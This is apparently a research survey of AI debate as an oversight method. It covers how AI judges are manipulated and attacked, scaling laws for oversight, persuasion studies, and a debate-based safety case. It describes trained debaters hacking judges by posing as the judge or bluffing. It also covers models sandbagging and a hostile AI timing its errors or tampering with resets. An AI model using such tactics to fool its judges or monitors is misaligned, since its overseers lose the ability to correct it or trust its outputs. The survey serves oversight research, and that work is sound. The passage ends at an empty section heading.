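Misra and colleagues had six AI models rank the arguments in 300 AI-generated debates. When the models ranked them directly, two models put a pair of arguments in the same order about 66% of the time, where random rankings would give 50%. When a formula produced each model's ranking, they agreed about 81% of the time. One argument for requiring search warrants came anywhere from 5th to 20th in the direct rankings, but with the formula it came first for five models and second for the sixth. Explaining to the models what makes an argument structurally strong did not on its own produce this improvement, and in the longer debates it made them agree much less.

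Agreement between judges is valuable, but judges can agree and still be wrong or manipulated. Misra and colleagues say that the scores don't measure truth and that they inherit any errors in the scoring of pairs. A small calculation with the necklace story shows how a liar could benefit. Suppose the accuser argues that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. An argument that nobody attacks has a strength of 1. If the opponent objects that the coat was in the closet, and the AI model scores this as a full attack, the pocket argument falls to 1/2. The accuser then invents the reply that the colonel had fetched his coat. If the model scores this as a full attack on the objection, the objection falls to 1/2 and the pocket argument rises to 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07, which is higher than if nobody had objected.

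An attacker with more time could also submit more arguments. Ten objections, each scored at only 0.3, would reduce an undefended argument to a quarter of its strength, and the honest side would have to answer them one by one. Limiting the number of arguments and checking the facts before applying the formula would both help, but someone would need to test the method against debaters who know how it works.

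Some evidence suggests that formal scoring can improve accuracy when nobody is attacking it. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), a formula applied to a map of the arguments gave the right answer 78.4% of the time on debate tasks. An AI judge that read the same arguments as text was right 73.9% of the time, and one that saw the map but made its own decision was right 75.1%. When the model was already at least 80% confident in its answer, however, the formula corrected 25 mistakes but introduced 33.

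Adding judges who discuss the case is riskier. Debate among AI judges can make verdicts less robust, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests two reasons. An assertive judge with a weak argument may win over the others, and a point raised early and repeated may become the basis for the whole discussion. Comparing the judges' separate verdicts before any discussion seems more useful. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the initial majority among the nine models was the best of three predictors of which verdicts would change under pressure. Dutta and Moharir likewise found that 75% of verdicts changed on pairs where their two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed. Disagreement can therefore mark cases that need more scrutiny, but 43% is far too high to treat agreement as a sign of safety.

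### From an average shift to the best manipulation

The 8.6-point shift in the detective debates is an average over 64 manipulations, but an attacker needs only the most effective one. If the true average is 8.6 points, an attacker who knew which manipulation worked best would gain at least that much under the same conditions. The average doesn't show how much more, because it would be the same whether all 64 manipulations added 8.6 points each or 48 did nothing and 16 added about 34 each.

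The study can't distinguish these possibilities because each manipulated debate had fewer than five judges on average. An attacker with money could find out by recruiting more. With about 93 judges per debate, a standard statistical test would usually distinguish a speech that wins 70% of verdicts from one that wins 50%. Testing all 64 debates this way would take about 6,000 judges. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, so at their rates the testing would cost less than $30,000. Dropping the weakest speeches early would reduce the cost.

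Searching with AI judges first would cost even less. An attacker could generate thousands of versions, keep those that moved every model, and pay people to judge only the most promising. The smaller shift among human judges suggests that some of the gain would not carry over to people, but nobody has measured how much would remain after a search this large.

The honest side can prepare too, but the opponents in the detective debates never did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much even the best manipulation would achieve against someone who heard it and replied.

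## Experiments with persuaders of unequal strength

To learn how much a stronger attacker gains, researchers have to vary only its strength. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one AI model tries to deceive another. They wanted to quantify the risk, as regulators already require for other dangerous technologies. The American limit on core damage in nuclear reactors, for example, is less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

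### Rating attackers and overseers

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one for how well it attacks and one for how well it oversees. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer who is 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

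They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once extra ability no longer helps. Ratings in a simple counting game, which a player can solve perfectly, roughly followed this pattern.

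| Game | The overseer's task | Who improved with general ability | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side with the right answer | The overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Both, the overseer faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | Both, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Mainly the overseer | 9.4% |

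In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the attackers. The debaters argue for three rounds about a question from one of four sets of 20. On three of the sets, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters at defeating a judge. On the fourth, capability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge may stay effective against very persuasive debaters.

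The percentages in the table are success rates for a chain of oversight. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, until the chain has covered 400 points of general ability. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is much less impressive than its large lead over the other three games suggests. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

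### Reading a ceiling off a curve

A curve gives a failure rate for each gap in ability, which is much closer to an absolute claim than a ranking of protocols is. If the curve were reliable, a developer could find the largest gap at which the failure rate, E, stays below 5%. By the Elo formula, the overseer would need to lead by about 510 points in the game to keep E that low.

But the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, from 1103 to 1377, so the estimates for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines past the data. Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side's skill levels off beyond that range. Small errors in the lines can change the estimates a great deal. In an invented example, an overseer's rating in a game is 200 points above the attacker's, so the overseer wins 76% of the time, and each extra point of general ability adds half a point to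 the attacker's rating. An attacker with 400 more points of ability would match the overseer's rating, and the overseer would win 50% of the time. If each extra point of ability added a full point outside the tested range, the overseer would win only 24%.

Extrapolation can also exaggerate the danger. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no harder for the overseer to catch than those of less capable attackers. Attackers can't improve much further in this way once nearly all their programs work.

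The curve also averages over questions. The attackers followed instructions to deceive but had not trained for it, so a trained attacker might do much better.

The debate curve has a more basic limitation as evidence about well-resourced liars, because each model's rating as an attacker comes from playing both debaters, so a stronger attacker always faces an equally strong opponent. This may be why the debaters' line is flat, which Engels and colleagues call an expected result of the adversarial format. Carro and colleagues likewise varied only the judge, so neither study shows what happens when the liar is stronger than its opponent.

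### What computing power adds to persuasion

Studies of persuasion have varied the persuader's strength much more thoroughly, though without an opposing debater. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models that differed in training computation by a factor of more than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in computation made a model about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive.

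The gain from size is modest. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined the later one differently after its main training. If the trend held, matching that difference through size alone would take about 160 times as much computing power. The trend was clear only among models that the researchers had refined in the same way, and size made no reliable difference among models refined by their own developers.

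An attacker can also use extra computing power during the conversation. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the persuader draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for two open models. It raised the smaller one from about 6 points to 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models from the leading companies, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

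These results suggest that raw computing power is less of a threat than the first estimates of an attacker's advantage might imply, but an attacker may not need to be rich. Someone with a small model and good data on what persuades people could do about as well as someone with a much larger model. The search was also small, at twelve drafts, and the experiments didn't measure how much an attacker would gain by testing thousands on a copy of the judge.

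### Experts against an AI at human speed

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI persuaders with people who had strong reasons to try hard. The four experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data, and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat random online workers by 8.2 points and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It also beat professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, came closest to matching the AI.

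The researchers then brought 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. They wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

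The AI lost its lead when it was limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under the limit, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

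This is good evidence that volume gives AI much of its advantage over people. It also suggests capping word counts and imposing delays in debates, which anyone can do easily. Several features of the experiment limit how much protection to expect from such rules.

The restriction reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of the best human group, coached champions, who moved listeners 9.7 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. A persuader that strong can still do plenty of harm by arguing for a falsehood.

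The researchers imposed both limits together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. Shorter messages may have reduced the material the AI could present, or the slower pace may have given listeners time to think of objections. The distinction matters for a written debate that the judge reads afterwards, because a delay between turns would have no effect there.

The number of claims also can't fully explain persuasiveness. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the restricted AI, yet they were equally persuasive. People may have chosen better claims or made each one more persuasive. An attacker who learned to do the same could evade part of the limit. The restricted AI had not been trained to argue briefly, and it was instructed to provide information, a strategy that works best when there is room for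 a lot of it.

A word limit also does not stop an attacker from drafting and testing short replies in private. Limiting the time between turns would restrict this only if the attacker could not prepare beforehand.

The same word limit applies to the honest debater. Suppose a false claim takes 20 words to make and 60 to refute. With 120 words each, the liar makes six claims and the honest debater refutes two, leaving four unanswered. With 600 words each, the liar makes 30 and the honest debater refutes ten, leaving 20. The tighter limit reduces the number of unanswered claims but not their share, which is two thirds in both cases. It helps if the judge is swayed by quantity, makes no difference if the judge cares what proportion of a case survives, and does harm if the true answer needs a long explanation.

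### Looking for an advantage for truth

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If the truth were also more persuasive on its own, an honest debater could still win while being somewhat weaker than the liar. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

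In the first of four studies, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was also about equally persuasive in both directions. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them.

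Truth did have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth study, which asked people to write a social media post, arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share far more than arguments for it did. People seem more careful about what they put their name to than about what they privately believe. A judge who has to publish a verdict might also be more careful, though Costello and colleagues didn't test that.

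A quiz experiment lets us compare the effect of greater persuasive skill on true and false answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid some people to answer correctly and others to push them towards right or wrong answers. In some conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the persuading instead.

| Persuader | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
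|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Replacing the human persuader with Claude raised accuracy by 4.4 points when the persuader was truthful and lowered it by 7.3 when it was lying. Lying appears to gain more from the change because people who are already right 70% of the time have less room to improve than to get worse. Comparing odds accounts for this. Claude roughly doubled the odds of whichever answer it argued for, true or false, while the human persuaders multiplied them by about 1.5 for true answers and 1.4 for false ones. By this measure, greater skill helped both sides about equally, and true answers had almost no advantage that could offset a difference in skill between persuaders.

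There is some contrary evidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, which would favour a sincere debater, but its questions were matters of opinion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning puzzles with known answers and found that truth had an advantage only among people who were already very confident. This advantage is little help to a judge who needs the debate because they don't know the answer.

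Experience with a dishonest adviser helps only if the judge can find out that the adviser was wrong. When Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently wrong AI 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. When the answers were not revealed, people followed the wrong AI 48% of the time and the right AI 38% of the time. In the quiz, some people remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. They could tell from their own knowledge that Claude was wrong, and they were less likely to follow Claude afterwards. On questions that nobody can check, judges have neither revealed answers nor their own knowledge to warn them.

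### Requiring accuracy

Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective, but its arguments for them raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction.

Part of this drop came from the AI declining to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. A rule that forces a determined attacker to be accurate might therefore weaken the attack by only about a third, even though the average effect fell by almost two thirds.

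The remaining effect came largely from true statements that gave a false impression, because the AI could pick suggestive facts and omit context. Fact-checking each statement would miss this kind of deception. Even without the instruction, most of what the AI said in favour of the theories was accurate.

Listeners are not very good at spotting false statements either. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. But lying didn't seem to help by itself. In the 2025 experiments, telling a large open model to make up evidence didn't make it more persuasive. Persuaders who made more claims tended to be less accurate, but their persuasiveness seems to have come from the number of claims.

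When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it argued against them in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. An attacker who could choose among these models would avoid GPT-5.2.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations an attacker could hold would be a mistake. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for 3,160 people to use in everyday life. For some of them, it argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little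 to distinguish from zero. Among other participants, a single open conversation on the subject moved support by 21 points.

The covert messages rarely reached people, and four in ten never encountered one, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. The messages that did reach people were also weak. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

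A judge in a debate is much more like someone in the open conversation, because the judge has to listen and the subject is the question in dispute. The result is more reassuring about a debater with a hidden goal, such as the one who kept mentioning a favourite steelmaker while defending a safe bridge. Brief asides in an argument about something else may have little effect on a human judge. They may also reduce the judge's goodwill towards the debater, since people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues caution that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

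Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This limits AI's influence on elections, but a debate judge gives the verdict right away, when the effect is strongest.

### What an opponent would change

The persuasion studies by Hackenburg, Costello, Liu, Jones, Velez and their colleagues all measured how one persuader affects a listener who hears nobody else. Their results are therefore estimates for consultancy, and they can't show how often a strong liar would win against an opposing debater.

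The quiz results allow a rough guess at how often a judge would be right if an opponent only added arguments for the other answer, assuming each side changes the odds by as much as it did alone. With Claude arguing for both answers, the two effects almost cancel, and the judge is right about 71% of the time, compared with 70% without any arguments. If a person defends the right answer and Claude defends the wrong one, the judge is right about 65% of the time, which is worse than with no arguments. If they swap sides, the figure is about 77%. Under this assumption, debate between equally strong persuaders barely helps the judge, and a stronger persuader always moves the judge toward its own answer.

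The assumption is too pessimistic if the honest debater can show the judge what is wrong with the other side's case, because the judge may then disregard a refuted claim or even hold it against the liar. The experiments with equally matched debaters, in which debate often made judges more accurate, suggest that this happens. The important question is how much of this effect remains when the honest side is weaker. A second AI could answer 37 claims, which a person who writes 50 words at a time can't do.

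The corrections in the study of conspiracy theories come closest to an opposing debater's reply. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second copy rebutted its false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So a rebuttal can completely undo a lie's effect on belief, at least when it comes immediately. But the first copy didn't get to respond, and the researchers had already told people which side had deceived them. An honest debater has to earn the judge's trust while the liar can still deny everything and accuse the honest side of lying.

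## Experiments that train debaters to win over a judge

A debater who trains against a judge gets tens of thousands of attempts and a score for each one. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, ran 512 debates at every step of training and estimated that a 100-step run cost about $250, or half a cent per debate. At the rates in the detective experiment, one human verdict costs as much as a thousand of these debates. After each step, the training procedure makes the debater more likely to repeat whatever won, whether or not anyone knows why it won.

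Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking happens when rewards rise because the model has learned to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

Tricks learned this way carry over to new questions. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new mathematics problems better than skill at solving them. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while the mathematics needed differs for each one.

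### Training with one, two and three turns

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that rate but soon passed it. The experimenters knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

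In the one-turn format, Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the two-turn format, Bob criticises her solution first, and in the three-turn format Alice then replies to him. One model plays both parts and learns from both. The players can reason privately, but the judge reads only what they present. Kenton and colleagues explain that a developer would keep only Alice's first answer after training. It is therefore acceptable for Bob to exaggerate or even lie, as long as Alice improves.

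They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85% and its MCC is 0.58. If it later accepts all 75 right solutions and 20 of the wrong ones, wrong solutions are twice as likely to be accepted as before. Its accuracy falls only to 80%, but its MCC falls to 0.40, which makes this increase easier to notice.

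In the one-turn format, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's rewards kept rising. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With Bob present, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that figure and the one-turn peak. Kenton and colleagues plot the decay but don't report its rate for any format.

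The stability matters more than the two extra points. Developers usually use an AI judge because they have no correct answers to check against, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Some of the stability may simply come from slower learning. To keep two-player training steady, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A model that learns more slowly will also take longer to learn how to fool the judge, so a comparison at the same training step favors debate.

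Alice learned a crude tactic when she trained without an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing whatever remains. Alice assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. Under that assumption, the order depends only on which of the first seven letters are still in the pile, which gives 2^7, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it later in the afternoon, and a full count gives 704. Alice also wrote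 in the solution that Bob "can't find flaws," although this format had no Bob, and included a judge's opinion that the solution is "Simple & correct." The real judge accepted the answer.

### A weaker judge and a bluffing critic

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve a problem by itself. Its MCC held up best with three turns and worst with one, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With three turns, she was nearly as accurate as she had been with two turns before the normal judge, which had not benefited from a third turn. The weakened judge also declined about as fast in three-turn debates as the normal judge did in two-turn debates, though it started lower.

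The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. In two-turn debates before the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed by making up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely accusing her of misreading the problem, often in bold type and capitals, and the judge was easy to sway. Letting Alice reply didn't make either debater more honest, and she used capitals and accusations too, but the judge went back to checking the mathematics and its verdicts improved.

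Bob could also be useful. In one solution, Alice claimed to have found the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers. Before the normal judge, with a limit of 100 words, Bob correctly pointed out that at her minimum, a cubic equation that needed three positive solutions had only one, so the numbers she required didn't exist. The judge rejected her answer.

Alice's accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error properly, so they would help an attacker whose mistake takes 300 words to expose.

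Another test bears directly on the 2018 premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, and he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him just for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do it reasonably well. So he could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble getting this judge to agree. They suspect the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

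They also instructed Alice to deceive the judge with wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she solved problems about as well as before, apparently because correct solutions were an easier way to win. When the judge was weak and Bob was told to mislead it, he kept inventing errors and the verdicts got worse, but Alice still improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model may give up an instruction more readily than a habit learned in training.

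### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues found a similar split between the solver and the judge. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder problems from a standard mathematics test, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. A proposer solved each problem and a critic attacked the solution, in debates of two or four turns. Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers.

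In the four-turn run, the weak judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps, or about 25,000 debates, because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often began by agreeing that the solution looked right, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, was also misled, but more slowly and less completely.

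The proposer probably kept improving because this kind of training compares each solution with other attempts at the same problem. If a critic's tirades halve every solution's chance of acceptance, correct solutions still do better than wrong ones, so training favours them. That may be good enough for a developer who wants only the proposer. But if someone used the trained pair to settle an actual dispute, the critic could get almost any correct answer rejected.

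This was a small study with curves from only one random seed, and Wells and colleagues worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the baseline. Kenton and colleagues argue that the model had nearly mastered the test beforehand, which led the team to cap its reasoning. Judge hacking was probably also worse because critics could write several hundred words and always spoke last.

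An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had tuned on human verdicts. During training, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained the same way also became more convincing, but their training didn't make the judge more accurate.

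The debaters almost doubled the amount of text they quoted from the story, while the consultants seem to have quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had never practised against. Across versions of the debating model, win rates before the two judges correlated at 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants were learning one judge's quirks, while the debaters were learning something more general. But both judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

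Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy, which was 77% after debates and 75% after reading arguments from two consultants who never saw each other's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found no benefit from rebuttals, in tests without training. If opponents help mainly by supplying the other side's evidence, a lie that has to be refuted step by step may survive this kind of debate.

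### From slower decay to a limit

A critic that slows the decay may only delay the judge's failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge starts out accepting 20% of wrong answers, and that every thousand steps of training add 20 percentage points without a critic but only 5 with one. The judge reaches 60% after 2,000 steps without a critic and after 8,000 with one. The attack takes four times as much training with debate, but an attacker with the resources for 8,000 steps can still reach 60%. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation to find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

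A curve that levels off is better evidence, but it may level off because the debaters have stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other and found little sign that either improved after about 40% of training. The judge may have stayed stable from then on because it had no more weaknesses that the debaters could exploit, or because this training method was no longer finding them.

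Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic problems against eight fixed judges, without a critic. The share of wrong answers accepted by the most resistant judge rose from about 20% to about 50%, then roughly levelled off. For the other judges, it ended between 76% and 99%. In one answer that fooled the most resistant judge, the sum of 5, 8 and 28 was given as 31. Within a family of models, larger judges were fooled less, which is a good reason to use the best judge available, but a judge that accepts half of all wrong answers is still not good enough.

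To show that decay stops at a tolerable level, researchers would need to keep training long after the curve flattens. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several training methods and fresh debaters rewarded only for getting wrong answers accepted. If the error rate approached the same low value each time, even as the training budget grew tenfold and then a hundredfold, a limit would be plausible. But this would show only that the training had found nothing worse, so an absolute claim would also need an argument that covers undiscovered strategies.

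Some experiments look for problems using less compute than training would. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by drawing many answers from a model and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. This method can strengthen the proposer and the critic separately. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score without a critic made them win more often but also made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on these problems but hurt on formal mathematics.

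Strengthening the critic made no detectable difference. This seems at odds with the preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment chose each answer separately, so its proposer never learned a trick that worked on every question. A fixed critic may be adequate until the proposer learns such a trick. But the study's main experiments used only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

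### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues made the fullest attempt to get from debate training to an absolute claim about the trained system. Their safety case, which sets out reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system will not do serious harm, covers an AI that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The AI might work on a question for 12 hours and send back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Another version of the model, trained to check papers, debates the result several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

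The argument has four main claims. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play. When they play that well, the AI gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. Continued training keeps that fraction below a stated limit while the AI is in use. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. The table breaks these claims down further.

| What has to be true | Support |
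|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play almost perfectly | Proof, under an idealised definition of "realistic" |
| Training has settled down | Observation that rewards have stopped rising |
| It has settled on almost perfect play | A result about much simpler games, and no way yet to rule out a model that holds back |
| Debate gives the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof, for stable arguments |
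| Examining every possible argument would give true answers | Theoretical arguments, with known exceptions |
| Human judges make few systematic mistakes, and the AI that stands in for them copies them faithfully | Trial debates and tests of the stand-in, mostly still to come |
| The relevant questions have stable arguments | None |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training, if the developer sets it up correctly |
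| Errors at that rate can't cause a disaster | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation, both specific to the system |

When Buhl and colleagues wrote this, the proofs were a placeholder for prover-estimator debate, which its inventors published soon afterwards. Their theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that training will find one. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language models with the protocol and found a problem with the incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

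One known exception is an argument that changes the meaning of a word. A debater might use "reliable" to mean "usually right" in one branch and "never dangerously wrong" in another. Each branch could satisfy the judge who reads it, and nobody would compare the two. Protocols that use cross-examination can catch this because they penalise a debater for inconsistent claims. Prover-estimator debate has no such penalty, and Buhl and colleagues hope that a later protocol will combine the two approaches.

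The most serious gap is that a model might avoid strategies that would earn high rewards, so training would never reinforce them. The debaters could then appear to have reached their best play when they hadn't. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting this but no working method. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates both slowed the removal of deliberate underperformance, so debate may be especially vulnerable to this problem.

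The training experiments support only a small part of the argument. Kenton and colleagues showed that a critic can keep a reward signal fairly accurate for longer on mathematics problems. They didn't establish the upper limit on the error rate that the second claim needs, and they didn't test the model in a research job. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

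*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases in general for justifying systems after they have been developed. In established safety-critical industries, a safety case is meant to guide how people deal with hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to this sketch, because it describes a hypothetical system and has so far been used mainly to identify missing research.

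### Why one success is enough to break it

The fourth claim depends on harm requiring many bad actions. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and each independently has a 1% chance of being bad, so ten are bad on average. If sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions, the chance of sabotage in one run is below one in a million. If a single bad action is enough, the chance is above 99.99% at the same error rate.

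Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error causes as much harm as a hostile and highly competent system could manage. But their limit on the number of errors is an average, and a hostile system might be able to choose when to make them. Over 100 runs, a 1% error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, enough for 30 in each of 33 runs. The developers reset the data centre to prevent such coordination, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same model might settle on the same plan without communicating.

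Debating the finished paper several times doesn't solve the problem either. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of passing a false paper in each debate, the chance of it passing all five debates would be about 0.03%. But if the paper exploits a mistake that the judge makes every time, it will pass all five.

The third claim also fails when one error can be disastrous, because continued training corrects a mistake only after it has happened. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating possible actions before the AI carries one out, which would catch some errors in time. They also hope that human judges' worst mistakes will be rarer than their trivial ones. That may be true of ordinary mistakes, but an attacker would look for the rare cases where judges make serious ones.

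The safety case covers only a model that its developer trains and continues to correct. If a company uses debate to decide whether to accept a contractor's software, the contractor can train a private model against a copy of the judge. The company can't inspect or continue that training, and the contractor may need to win only once.

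## Evidence from courts, where richer parties argue before a judge

Insurers, prosecutors and tax authorities repeatedly argue the same kinds of case, often against someone who has never been to court. They are in a similar position to a contractor who has practised against a copy of the judge. Courts have long decided between unequal parties, but their records rarely show which side should have won.

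### Repeat players and one-shotters

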